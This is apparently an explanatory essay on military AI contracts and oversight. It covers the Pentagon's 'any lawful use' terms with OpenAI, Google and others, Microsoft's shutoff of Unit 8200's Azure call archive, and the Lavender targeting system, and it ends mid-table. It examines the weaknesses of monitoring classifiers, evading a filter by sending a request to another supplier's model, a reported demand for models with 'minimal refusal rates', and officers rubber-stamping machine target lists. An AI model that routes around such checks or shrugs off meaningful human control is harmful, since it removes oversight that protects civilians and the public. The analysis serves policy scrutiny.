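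Other orders in the memorandum also affect control. Hegseth wanted the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the areas where the department had to eliminate "blockers", and set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements. He also accepted some risk that models would not behave as their developers and users intend, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In a speech three days later, he described responsible AI as truthful AI that the department uses securely and lawfully, according to a legal commentary on LexBlog.

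The memorandum also gave priority to GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to the Pentagon's three million military and civilian staff. The department had launched it the month before, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. More than 1.3 million people used it in its first five months and wrote tens of millions of prompts, according to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release of May 1. If a monitoring classifier flagged one in a thousand of those prompts, reviewers would have tens of thousands to read. The Pentagon continued to test products after the memorandum, at least for unclassified work. It added an OpenAI product to its approved tools on August 31 only after months of security checks, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

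### From the supplier's policy to the law

An "any lawful use" clause replaces the supplier's usage policy with whatever limits the law already sets. The strength of those limits depends on what the law forbids and who interprets it. In a secret programme, the department's own lawyers interpret the law first, and their interpretation is often final. The supplier may not know enough about the programme to challenge them, and people affected by the programme rarely learn that they have grounds to sue.

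Under the clause, a supplier whose model refuses a lawful request, or whose filters block one, may now be failing to deliver what it sold, though the clause does not by itself switch off those refusals or filters. Civilian agencies may get similar rights. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, has proposed that contractors grant an irrevocable licence to use their AI for any lawful government purpose while a contract lasts, as the legal blog Subject to Inquiry (2026) explains. The law firm Thompson Hine points out that a clause worded this way leaves "lawful Government purpose" undefined.

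Suppose a military office buys a year of location records from a data broker. Phone apps collected them from a million Americans, and each record gives a device number, a place and a time. An analyst could follow one phone by hand, taking the place where it spends its nights as the owner's home and the place where it spends its days as the owner's work. A model that writes and runs its own searches could do this for all million phones, then list the home addresses of everyone who attended a certain protest. Senator Elizabeth Warren, in a letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026), states that the Pentagon regularly acquires vast commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data. If the department's lawyers conclude that the purchase was legal and that no statute restricts the analysis, the clause permits it. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance would have forbidden it. (Intelligence agencies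 have further rules of their own on information about Americans.)

A drone that compares camera images with stored descriptions of targets and then attacks without human approval is a lethal autonomous weapon. Warren, citing the Congressional Research Service, writes that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using such weapons. Under the laws of war, an indiscriminate attack would be a crime even if a machine chose the target, but those laws do not prohibit letting a machine choose. A Pentagon directive sets a more specific limit by requiring that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives. A supplier that knew its model often mistook farm trucks for military ones could warn the department, but under the "any lawful use" clause it could not forbid the use unless the errors were bad enough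 to make the weapon unlawful.

### What OpenAI's contract prohibits

OpenAI accepted the "any lawful use" clause and says it also kept its own limits. In July 2025, the Pentagon's digital and AI office awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). OpenAI signed an extension to classified networks on February 27, 2026, the day of the deadline Hegseth had given Anthropic. A day later it defended the deal in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which quotes parts of the contract and names three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI also claims that the agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

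The contract wording is weaker than the red lines. It opens by allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". It prohibits using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The ban on other high-stakes decisions has the same condition. This part of the contract therefore requires a human only where an existing rule already does, so it adds little to those rules in the drone example.

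OpenAI says the government could not loosen the contract by changing those rules later, because the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today". The published extracts only partly support this. They give a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, January 25, 2023, but in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control mentions policy without a date. The years attached to the surveillance statutes, such as 1947 and 1978, are just part of their names. Other parts of the contract may specify that later changes to the rules don't apply, but The Intercept (2026) noted in March that OpenAI had released only snippets of it.

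The first version was weakest on surveillance. It prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", which would have left location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers available for analysis, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). After an outcry, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Emil Michael to renegotiate the text. The new wording, published by OpenAI on March 2, bans "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It adds that the department understands the ban to cover deliberate tracking or monitoring with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

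This forbids the search for protesters' addresses, and it puts the department's interpretation on record, which would help OpenAI in a dispute. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave some room for surveillance described as unintended. An office that searched the same records for foreign agents, and built profiles of thousands of Americans in the process, could say it never meant to monitor them. Warren asked Hegseth whether the agreements allow such "incidental, non-targeted surveillance".

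OpenAI also says the Pentagon "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. That promise matters because these agencies do much of the work in question, but the new contract language OpenAI quotes does not include it.

### Who could verify OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI relies more on technology and staff than on contract wording. Its first safeguard is to deploy its models only in the cloud, and not on "edge devices", which are computers in the field, such as one inside a drone. The company argues that its models therefore cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons would need to carry the model on board. This is a good argument for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio, but it is less convincing for a model in a data centre that picks targets and sends the coordinates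 to a weapon over a working link. The Pentagon and the operator of the data centre can verify where the model's weights are. OpenAI can do so only as far as its access to the classified site allows, and an outside inspector would need the same access.

The second safeguard is what OpenAI calls its safety stack, the training, filters and classifiers around the model. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over the stack, and that running and updating classifiers will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. If so, OpenAI has much more control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, whose monitor could not block anything and whose scores Anthropic never saw. But in its statement, OpenAI does not say which classifiers stay on, whether they block requests or only flag them, or whether the results ever leave the classified network.

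Even a good classifier would struggle with the two examples. A table of device numbers and places doesn't show who sold it or whether the phones' owners are Americans, and a request to rank six vehicles by military value doesn't show whether the ranking goes to an officer or straight to a weapon. The department could check how often the classifiers flag something, and so could OpenAI's staff if the department lets them see the results. Neither is disinterested, because a reported breach would embarrass the department and endanger OpenAI's contract.

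As a third safeguard, OpenAI promises that engineers with security clearances will help the government use the system, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that the news site obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The amendment of February 27 allows OpenAI to place engineers in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run American military operations, to help government staff install and use the system. The amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", which might specify what the engineers can see, but the government blacked out all of it.

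An engineer who sits beside the users will learn things that would not appear in any log. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept. OpenAI's engineers at the commands might be able to find out. But their clearances bind them to secrecy, so they could report only to people with the clearance and the need to know. Those people might not include the executives who decide whether to end the contract. The department can verify who the engineers are and what they may see. Congress could ask, but the public must rely on what OpenAI says.

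OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement, "as with any contract", if the government broke the terms. But Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* explains that a standard clause in many federal contracts requires a supplier to keep working while a dispute is pending, so a company that stopped in protest would probably be in breach itself. That clause may not apply to OpenAI's agreement. The journalist Jack Poulson notes that the Pentagon made its awards to OpenAI and Anthropic as Other Transaction Agreements, which fall outside the ordinary procurement rules. OpenAI's rights if the government breaches the agreement therefore depend on its text, which is unpublished.

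Termination is also a crude remedy. OpenAI would first have to discover the breach, then withdraw from every lawful user to stop an unlawful one. It would do so knowing how the Pentagon had treated Anthropic. A right to suspend a single command or use would be easier to exercise, but the published extracts contain no such right.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

OpenAI says it is not giving the Pentagon "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. In September 2026 the released papers raised a question about this claim. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported on contract document P00003, which lists what OpenAI had to deliver, including "OpenAI Mission Models". The document defines these as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". A separate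 paper, which both sides signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed to a version of P00003 that day.

OpenAI denies that it agreed to the phrase. Its spokesman said that the document looked like an early draft from the department, and that the department had removed the language after OpenAI rejected it. But The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. When asked, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed to The Intercept that this was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard the confirmation. A Pentagon official then suggested "stray voltage or wires crossing" as an explanation. He promised a full account of the mistake but stopped replying. Days after withdrawing the confirmation, the lawyer said that the document was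 not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

The Pentagon's denial is narrower than OpenAI's. Its spokesman said that the phrase is not in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which would be true even if the two sides had agreed to it on February 6 and replaced it three weeks later. The amendment of February 27 has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted the text. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT, but it published the lawyer's retraction and both denials along with the original document. The evidence does not establish what OpenAI signed on February 6, but on either account the Pentagon asked for a model that would seldom refuse.

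That request may have a legitimate purpose. The consumer version of ChatGPT declines to rank targets for a drone strike, and military staff planning a lawful strike would not want that refusal. Refusals can also obstruct harmless work, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found with Claude. But Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". The definition does not firmly support either reading, because it gives no number and does not identify the requests that the model should stop refusing. A better clause would list those requests. Training a model to answer questions about targeting is different from training it to answer everything, and with a list, a tester could check that the model had been trained only for the former.

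Refusal also matters more on a classified network than elsewhere, because a model can refuse a request without anyone monitoring its use, while a classifier needs someone to maintain it and review its flags. If OpenAI did train most refusals out of its military models, its protection would depend largely on the classifiers and the cleared staff, the parts of the arrangement with the least public information.

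### The terms for Google and xAI

Google extended its existing Pentagon contract to classified networks in late April 2026. The news site The Information obtained details of the terms, and other outlets repeated them. The table compares the reported terms with the wording OpenAI has published.

| | OpenAI | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
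| Autonomous weapons | The system may not "independently direct" them where law or policy requires human control | The system should not be used for them without appropriate human oversight and control |
| Surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | The system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, apparently with the same qualification |
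| Filters and safety settings | OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" | Google must help adjust them at the government's request |
| Say over operations | A right to terminate if the government breaks the terms | No right to "control or veto" lawful decisions |

The fourth row shows the most important difference for control. According to Tom's Hardware and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), the department can ask for a filter that blocks too much to be loosened, and Google has to help. OpenAI says it decides such things itself. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes a denial of any veto, which makes Google's limits on weapons and surveillance look more like a shared statement of intent. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called them "aspirational language with no legal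 restrictions". The qualification about human oversight is also odd when applied to surveillance, since it suggests mass surveillance of Americans would be acceptable if somebody supervised it.

Google's management has stood by the deal. After more than 600 employees signed a letter of protest to the chief executive, the company answered in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military, according to Fortune (2026). A supplier has most of its influence before it signs, and Google still declines some projects. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware. Years earlier, it similarly left Project Maven by choosing not to seek further work after staff protests.

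Much less is public about xAI, which reached its agreement for classified systems in February, before OpenAI did. Fortune lists xAI with OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that accepted terms similar to Google's. The documents The Intercept obtained on Google and xAI lack the section on system oversight that OpenAI's contain. This may mean little, because The Intercept was still waiting for the documents on Google's and xAI's classified deployments.

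By May 1 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on its classified networks: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, a start-up that had not yet released a model to the public. The Pentagon says it wants to avoid dependence on any one supplier. Using several suppliers is sensible procurement, but it also weakens every supplier's restrictions. If OpenAI's classifier blocks a request, the user may be able to send it to another company's model on the same network, so the most permissive supplier could in practice set the limit for all of them.

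### Who should decide

The Pentagon defends the clause with the same democratic argument as the America First Policy Institute, which is that a private company should not dictate decisions that belong to accountable officials. If each supplier wrote its own rules, what an American unit could lawfully do would depend on which model it had bought, and a change of chief executive could alter military policy. Some critics of military AI share part of this worry. Khlaaf told The Intercept that companies are gaining power over matters "that are ultimately state obligations", including the guardrails meant to constrain a state's military use.

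The suppliers' best reply is that they know where their models fail. The Pentagon accepts this in its 2025 agreements with all four companies, where it asks them for "risk forecasting" on the grounds that AI developers can help the department understand the risks of future models. Khlaaf thinks this trust is misplaced and wants independent assessors instead. She says the companies' forecasts have had little evidence behind them and have favoured speculative dangers that serve the companies' interests. Her objection is a reason not to take a supplier's word that its model is safe, but it has less force when a supplier warns that its own model is unfit for a task, because the supplier loses business by saying so.

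The argument from expertise also supports one of the two disputed limits better than the other. Developers have test results on whether a model can tell a soldier from a farmer, which is a technical question, though the answer may change with the next model. But they have no special standing on whether the government should be able to map the movements of a million citizens, which is a political question. To defend a limit on such surveillance, suppliers have to rely on Amodei's other argument, that the law lags behind the technology, and add that a contract can impose the limit until the law catches up.

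Legislation on military AI has advanced slowly. In April Axios judged that Congress was far from passing any limits. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was then promoting a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, because an operator with less time than that may simply approve whatever the machine proposes. In June Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). By July a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), though a panel's approval does not make them law.

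The democratic argument for the clause would be stronger if elected legislators knew what the department had agreed to. Warren complained on July 6 that, despite earlier requests, the Pentagon had told Congress only that the contracts allow lawful operational use on classified systems. She asked for the full text of all eight agreements and the proposed changes the two sides had exchanged during negotiations.

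## Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

On September 25, 2025, Microsoft switched off some of the cloud storage and AI services it sold to Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit and a rough counterpart of the American National Security Agency. Microsoft could do this because Unit 8200 had put its data on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, in data centres that Microsoft ran. Anthropic could not have done the same to the Pentagon, because Claude ran on networks the company could not reach. Microsoft's action was the first known case of an American technology company halting services to the Israeli military since the war in Gaza began, according to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*, relaying a report in The Guardian.

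### What the unit kept on Azure

The Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, had revealed the arrangement on August 6, drawing on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's own servers could hold the phone calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians whom it regarded as suspects, but its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to keep everyone's. In late 2021 he met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won his support for a separate area within Azure, adapted to the unit's needs. Engineers from both organisations then worked on it in daily contact, and the unit began storing the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank. Several Israeli sources said the goal was "a million calls an hour".

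Because the archive stores everyone's calls, an officer can later listen to those of a person who attracted no suspicion at the time. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza, and that it often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. One officer said that when the army lacked a good reason to arrest someone, it would "find the excuse" in the archive. Others said the recordings had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks.

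By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, and smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. +972 Magazine converts the Dutch total from terabytes to roughly 200 million hours of audio. Dozens of army units bought Azure services, and the documents do not show how much of the data was Unit 8200's. According to Ynet, the Guardian's follow-up reported that up to 8,000 terabytes later left the Netherlands. At the same conversion rate, that is about 140 million hours of audio, or some 70,000 years of full-time listening for one person.

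An archive of that size is of little use without software to transcribe, translate and search it. Microsoft lists language translation among the services it sells to Israel's defence ministry. It has confirmed that the ministry used its AI services but has not said which of them the unit applied to the calls. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) reports that Azure also offers models for recognising patterns, identifying targets and analysing communications on a large scale.

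### Why the first review found nothing

Microsoft had already investigated once, after protests by employees and earlier press reports. It carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm, which it did not name, to look for further facts. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. On May 15, 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, and no sign that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service.

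Microsoft acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers and devices, or what happens in the Israeli government's main cloud, which other companies supply. It added that armies usually use their own software or a defence contractor's for surveillance and operations, and that it had supplied no software of that kind. The Israeli army's target-listing program, Lavender, would be an example of such software. All this may be true, but it does not explain how the review missed the phone calls, which were in Microsoft's own data centres.

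Part of the explanation is that Microsoft does not open its customers' files in such an investigation. The reviewers also looked mainly for harm to people in Gaza, and Microsoft has no record of what an officer did after listening to a stored recording.

The reviewers also depended on what employees told them. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew the unit's servers were full and the files were audio, adding that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Microsoft replied that it had never been aware of the surveillance and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. Both accounts could be accurate if what people in Israel guessed never reached headquarters. According to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, Microsoft sent a team to Israel in 2026 to look into a claim that local management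 had not been fully open about how the ministry used its systems.

Some of those employees may not have been free to talk. Microsoft later listed its oversight of security clearances in certain countries as something to review, though it has not said that Israeli clearances kept anyone silent. OpenAI's cleared engineers at American military commands could be in the same position.

### What the second review relied on

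The August article gave Microsoft a specific unit to investigate, the kind of data to look for and the data's location. Nine days later the company announced a second review, saying that the article had raised "additional and precise allegations". It hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct the review with technical help from a consulting firm, and pointed out that its standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

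The investigators again did not read the customer's content. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), a message from Microsoft's president to its employees, says they reviewed financial statements, internal documents, emails and other messages. Smith reported evidence of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. A cloud company has to measure how much each customer stores and which services it runs, at least for billing. Such measurements can show that an account holds thousands of terabytes, but not that a given file is a conversation between two people in Hebron. The Guardian learned about the content from its sources. Smith thanked the newspaper and acknowledged that its sources had information "we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

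That obstacle was Microsoft's promise not to open customers' files. Microsoft has good reason to keep it, since few hospitals or banks would store records with a company that opened files whenever it grew suspicious. But the promise also meant that Microsoft, in trying to control an intelligence agency's use of its services, could see the quantity of data and very little else.

Some news reports made the finding sound firmer than it was. AP News' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) stated that the review "had determined" that Microsoft's products were helping with mass surveillance. The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services* relayed The Guardian's report that Microsoft had told Israeli officials the unit had violated its terms. In his message to employees, Smith cited only evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting". A supplier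 can act on less proof than a court would need, so it can act faster but is also more likely to make a mistake. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* states that the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms, but Microsoft has not published the ministry's answer.

Microsoft disabled "specified" subscriptions. An Azure subscription is an account under which a customer runs and pays for a group of services, so the company could disable some and leave the others running. OpenAI's published contract terms do not provide for this kind of partial shutoff. The ministry kept its other Microsoft software and cloud services, including AI translation, and Microsoft kept helping defend Israel against cyberattacks.

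### Where the recordings went

The unit moved the recordings hastily after the August article, and they had probably left Microsoft's servers by the time the company acted. The Guardian's sources said the recordings might be going to Amazon Web Services, according to Ynet. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to requests for comment. Microsoft later confirmed that the customer had moved its data to another provider, which it did not name.

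In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, alleged that Microsoft had helped with the move. Its complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission included screenshots that whistleblowers said came from Microsoft's internal systems. According to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025), the council claims that the transfer to Israel began on August 7, a day after the article, and that Microsoft raised the ministry's storage quotas to make it possible. These quotas limit how much data a customer can send to and from its accounts at any one time. Moving 8,000 terabytes in the nine days before the second review began would have required a steady rate of about 80 gigabits per second, so a limit could have slowed the transfer considerably.

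Microsoft answered that customers own their data, that this customer chose to move it and that the move "in no way impeded our investigation". The claim about the investigation is plausible, because the investigators never meant to open the files. But a European regulator might have wanted to open them, and could no longer seize them once they had left Europe. The council argues that moving the files concealed evidence from the authorities.

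If the claim about the quotas is right, Microsoft had a milder option than a shutdown. It could have left the service running and declined to raise the quotas, which would have kept most of the evidence in place for a while without cutting off officers who were listening for attacks. But holding a customer's data against its wishes is also drastic, and other governments would notice. Microsoft cut off the service 50 days after the article appeared, and the customer apparently needed far less time than that to move its data.

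The Data Protection Commission was still assessing the complaint that December. European law allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or about $11 billion for Microsoft at the time.

### What changed in 2026

The inquiry later extended to other Israeli units. Globes reported that in May 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, left after the investigation, as did several managers in its governance department, and that Microsoft put the office under its French subsidiary. In a joint letter described in Access Now's *Microsoft come clean about your ties to the Israeli military*, rights groups including Amnesty International then called on the company to publish its findings.

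Microsoft published a summary in June, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, a review of how it oversees security clearances, regular reviews of its policies as circumstances change, and clearer guidance for employees. It had also opened a channel for employees to report misuse anonymously. These measures should make it more likely that a worried engineer in Israel reaches someone at headquarters, but they do not let Microsoft see more of what a customer does on its servers.

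The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* points out that nobody examined the contents of the military data, and that the summary leaves out the departures in Israel. The review was also a weak independent check, because Microsoft chose the law firm and decided how much of its work to make public.

Insiders remain the main source of information. On December 7, 2026, two campaign groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft over Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits to work, travel for medical care or visit family. The groups say, based on whistleblowers' records, that Microsoft's Dutch servers handle monitoring, security and authentication for the app, according to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*.

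### Relying on a foreign supplier

Israeli officials played down the loss. A senior defence source told The Jerusalem Post that the decision was not harming the army's operations, and other military officials said the unit had backed up its data beforehand. They had an obvious reason to say so. In August the army had told +972 Magazine that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own records. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* said the decision could well damage national security, because the recordings help the army detect planned attacks. Israel Hayom noted that the unit had lost its AI analysis tools and would need time to move to another cloud. A unit can copy recordings in days, but it then has to rebuild the software that searches them.

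*Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security*, an opinion article from the Israel Democracy Institute, treats the episode as a warning. Israel's command systems, battlefield maps and airport face recognition also depend on commercial clouds, and the author fears that a foreign company's compliance staff could switch them off during a war.

A government that shares this fear could buy its own servers. Unit 8200 went to Microsoft because it had too much data for the army's servers, but one source told +972 Magazine that moving the data to Azure cost significantly more than buying the equipment would have. Sariel's enthusiasm for the cloud may have mattered more than price in the decision not to buy servers, although buying them would not have given the unit help from Microsoft's engineers.

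Israel's other answer is Nimbus, a government cloud contract that Amazon and Google won in 2021. They agreed to run data centres in Israel, which keeps the data away from foreign regulators. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that human rights laws in countries such as France and Germany might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. According to Globes, Amazon and Google are also thought to have accepted terms that make it hard for them to cancel. The Israel Democracy Institute's author still sees a risk, because the two companies have their own usage policies and could turn off a server in Israel from California. A contract can make a shutdown expensive, but damages awarded two years later would not restore service during a battle.

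A customer's easiest precaution against being cut off is to keep a second copy of its data and have another supplier ready, which is roughly what Unit 8200 seems to have done. This makes a restriction by any one supplier much less effective. Microsoft ended its part in the surveillance, but nothing public indicates that the surveillance stopped. Stopping it would have required the other large cloud companies to refuse the same data, or a law binding all of them.

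Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, still sees value in what Microsoft did. He argues that a supplier may be the only outsider able to say no to security agencies, because courts tend to defer to them and the agencies' internal watchdogs are unreliable, especially after a failure like that of October 7, 2023. He also warns that if companies do this often, agencies will avoid private suppliers, especially foreign ones. They would then run their systems where no supplier can monitor them or intervene, as the Pentagon did with Claude.

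By May 2026, units of Israel's defence ministry had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure from Microsoft to Amazon and Google, according to estimates cited by Globes. Both the ministry and Microsoft wanted to renew their contract at the end of the year on a smaller scale. The Microsoft products still in use were mostly simple applications such as desktop software, and Microsoft cannot see how customers use those on their own machines.

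## Lavender: human approval of machine-made target lists

Microsoft could only switch off whole accounts, but armed forces usually rely on a safeguard much closer to each attack. When they use decision-support systems, software that recommends or ranks options such as targets, they require a person to approve each recommendation before anyone carries it out. The Israeli army's Lavender is the most disputed example. Most public knowledge of it comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked with AI that generated targets.

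### How the officers describe Lavender

According to these officers, Lavender scores almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The army trained it on data about known members, and it scores other people by how closely they resemble those members. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200 describes a similar system and lists features that might raise a person's score, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or changing address often. The last two become common among ordinary people displaced by war.

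Anyone who scores above a chosen threshold becomes a potential target. At its peak the list held about 37,000 people. In earlier wars the army had bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, a few dozen in all, and officers had cross-checked the evidence on each one. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever their rank, although it had not kept track of the junior ones.

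About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found 90 percent of them correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without looking at the raw intelligence or asking why a person had scored highly. For junior militants, the only remaining identity check was for an officer to confirm that the person was male, usually by listening to the voice, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day, and felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

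The army then estimated how many civilians a strike would kill, but two sources said that in the first weeks it accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Other programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person came home.

B. thought the most common mistake occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son or an older brother, which listening for a man's voice could not catch. Lavender also marked police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants and people who shared a militant's name and nickname. Some of these errors may come from the training data. A source who had worked with the data science team said that this data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, so the system learned to treat some civilian communication patterns as suspicious.

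### The army's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told The Guardian, which had also received the officers' accounts, that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It also said that its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful, and that commanders assess the expected harm to civilians for each strike.

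Part of this is compatible with what the officers said, since the army was describing its directives and the officers were describing what they did, which may have differed. The army's denial that it uses prediction is harder to accept. +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that the machine was first used in May 2021. He also stressed that people make the final decisions.

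The officers' account has weak points too. Only B. gave the figure of 20 seconds, though other sources also said that the only check was of the target's sex. The sources also disagree about timing. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, but others said that the army began to adopt the lists wholesale at about that time. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) state in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, citing The Washington Post, that the early reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect". They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

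The sources had different motives, which makes a concerted attack on the army less likely. Yuval Abraham, who reported the story, has said that some of the people who talk to him "don't see what's wrong with what they did", according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network. One of the six sources defended the reliance on Lavender outright. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the army used in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. But nobody outside the army has examined Lavender. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the army gives them access to its systems.

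### What 20 seconds allows

Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours. Ten officers working eight hours a day would finish in less than three days. (Nobody has reported that officers checked all 37,000, and the army did not bomb everyone on the list.)

Reviewing each person for half an hour would take 18,500 hours, or 37 days for fifty officers working ten hours a day. That is slow in a war, but a large army could manage it, so the length of the list alone did not rule out a serious review. B.'s figures also suggest that officers had time, since sixty checks of 20 seconds take 20 minutes, a small part of a shift. He said officers looked more carefully at first but stopped doing so once the system was "getting it right" most of the time. Another officer said that with a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it".

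Extra time would have helped only if the officers had more evidence to examine. To find out that a militant's brother now had the phone, an officer would need recent recordings, the phone's movements and perhaps a second source. An officer with only a score and a voice to go on could learn little more in half an hour than in 20 seconds. Article 36's standard for meaningful human control would have required officers to know why Lavender suggested a target, but the sources said they did not have to. They also had little authority to refuse, since the army essentially asked them to treat Lavender's decision as an order.

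+972 describes the 90 percent figure in one place as accuracy in identifying people affiliated with Hamas and in another as accuracy in identifying members of its military wing. The difference matters because Hamas also ran Gaza's government and employed police officers and clerks. If the figure refers to fighters and held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked.

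### What a lower threshold does

It probably did not hold for the whole list, because the threshold changed. B. said that on days with too few targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Officers were under constant pressure to supply more targets.

Suppose a system scores a million adults, of whom 30,000 are militants. With the threshold at 90, it marks 60 percent of the militants and 0.2 percent of everyone else. At 80, it marks 75 percent of the militants and 1 percent of everyone else, and at 70, 85 percent and 3 percent. These numbers are invented, but the first row of the table roughly matches Lavender's reported error rate.

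| Threshold | Militants marked | Other people marked | Total marked | Share wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 18,000 | 1,940 | 19,940 | 10% |
| 80 | 22,500 | 9,700 | 32,200 | 30% |
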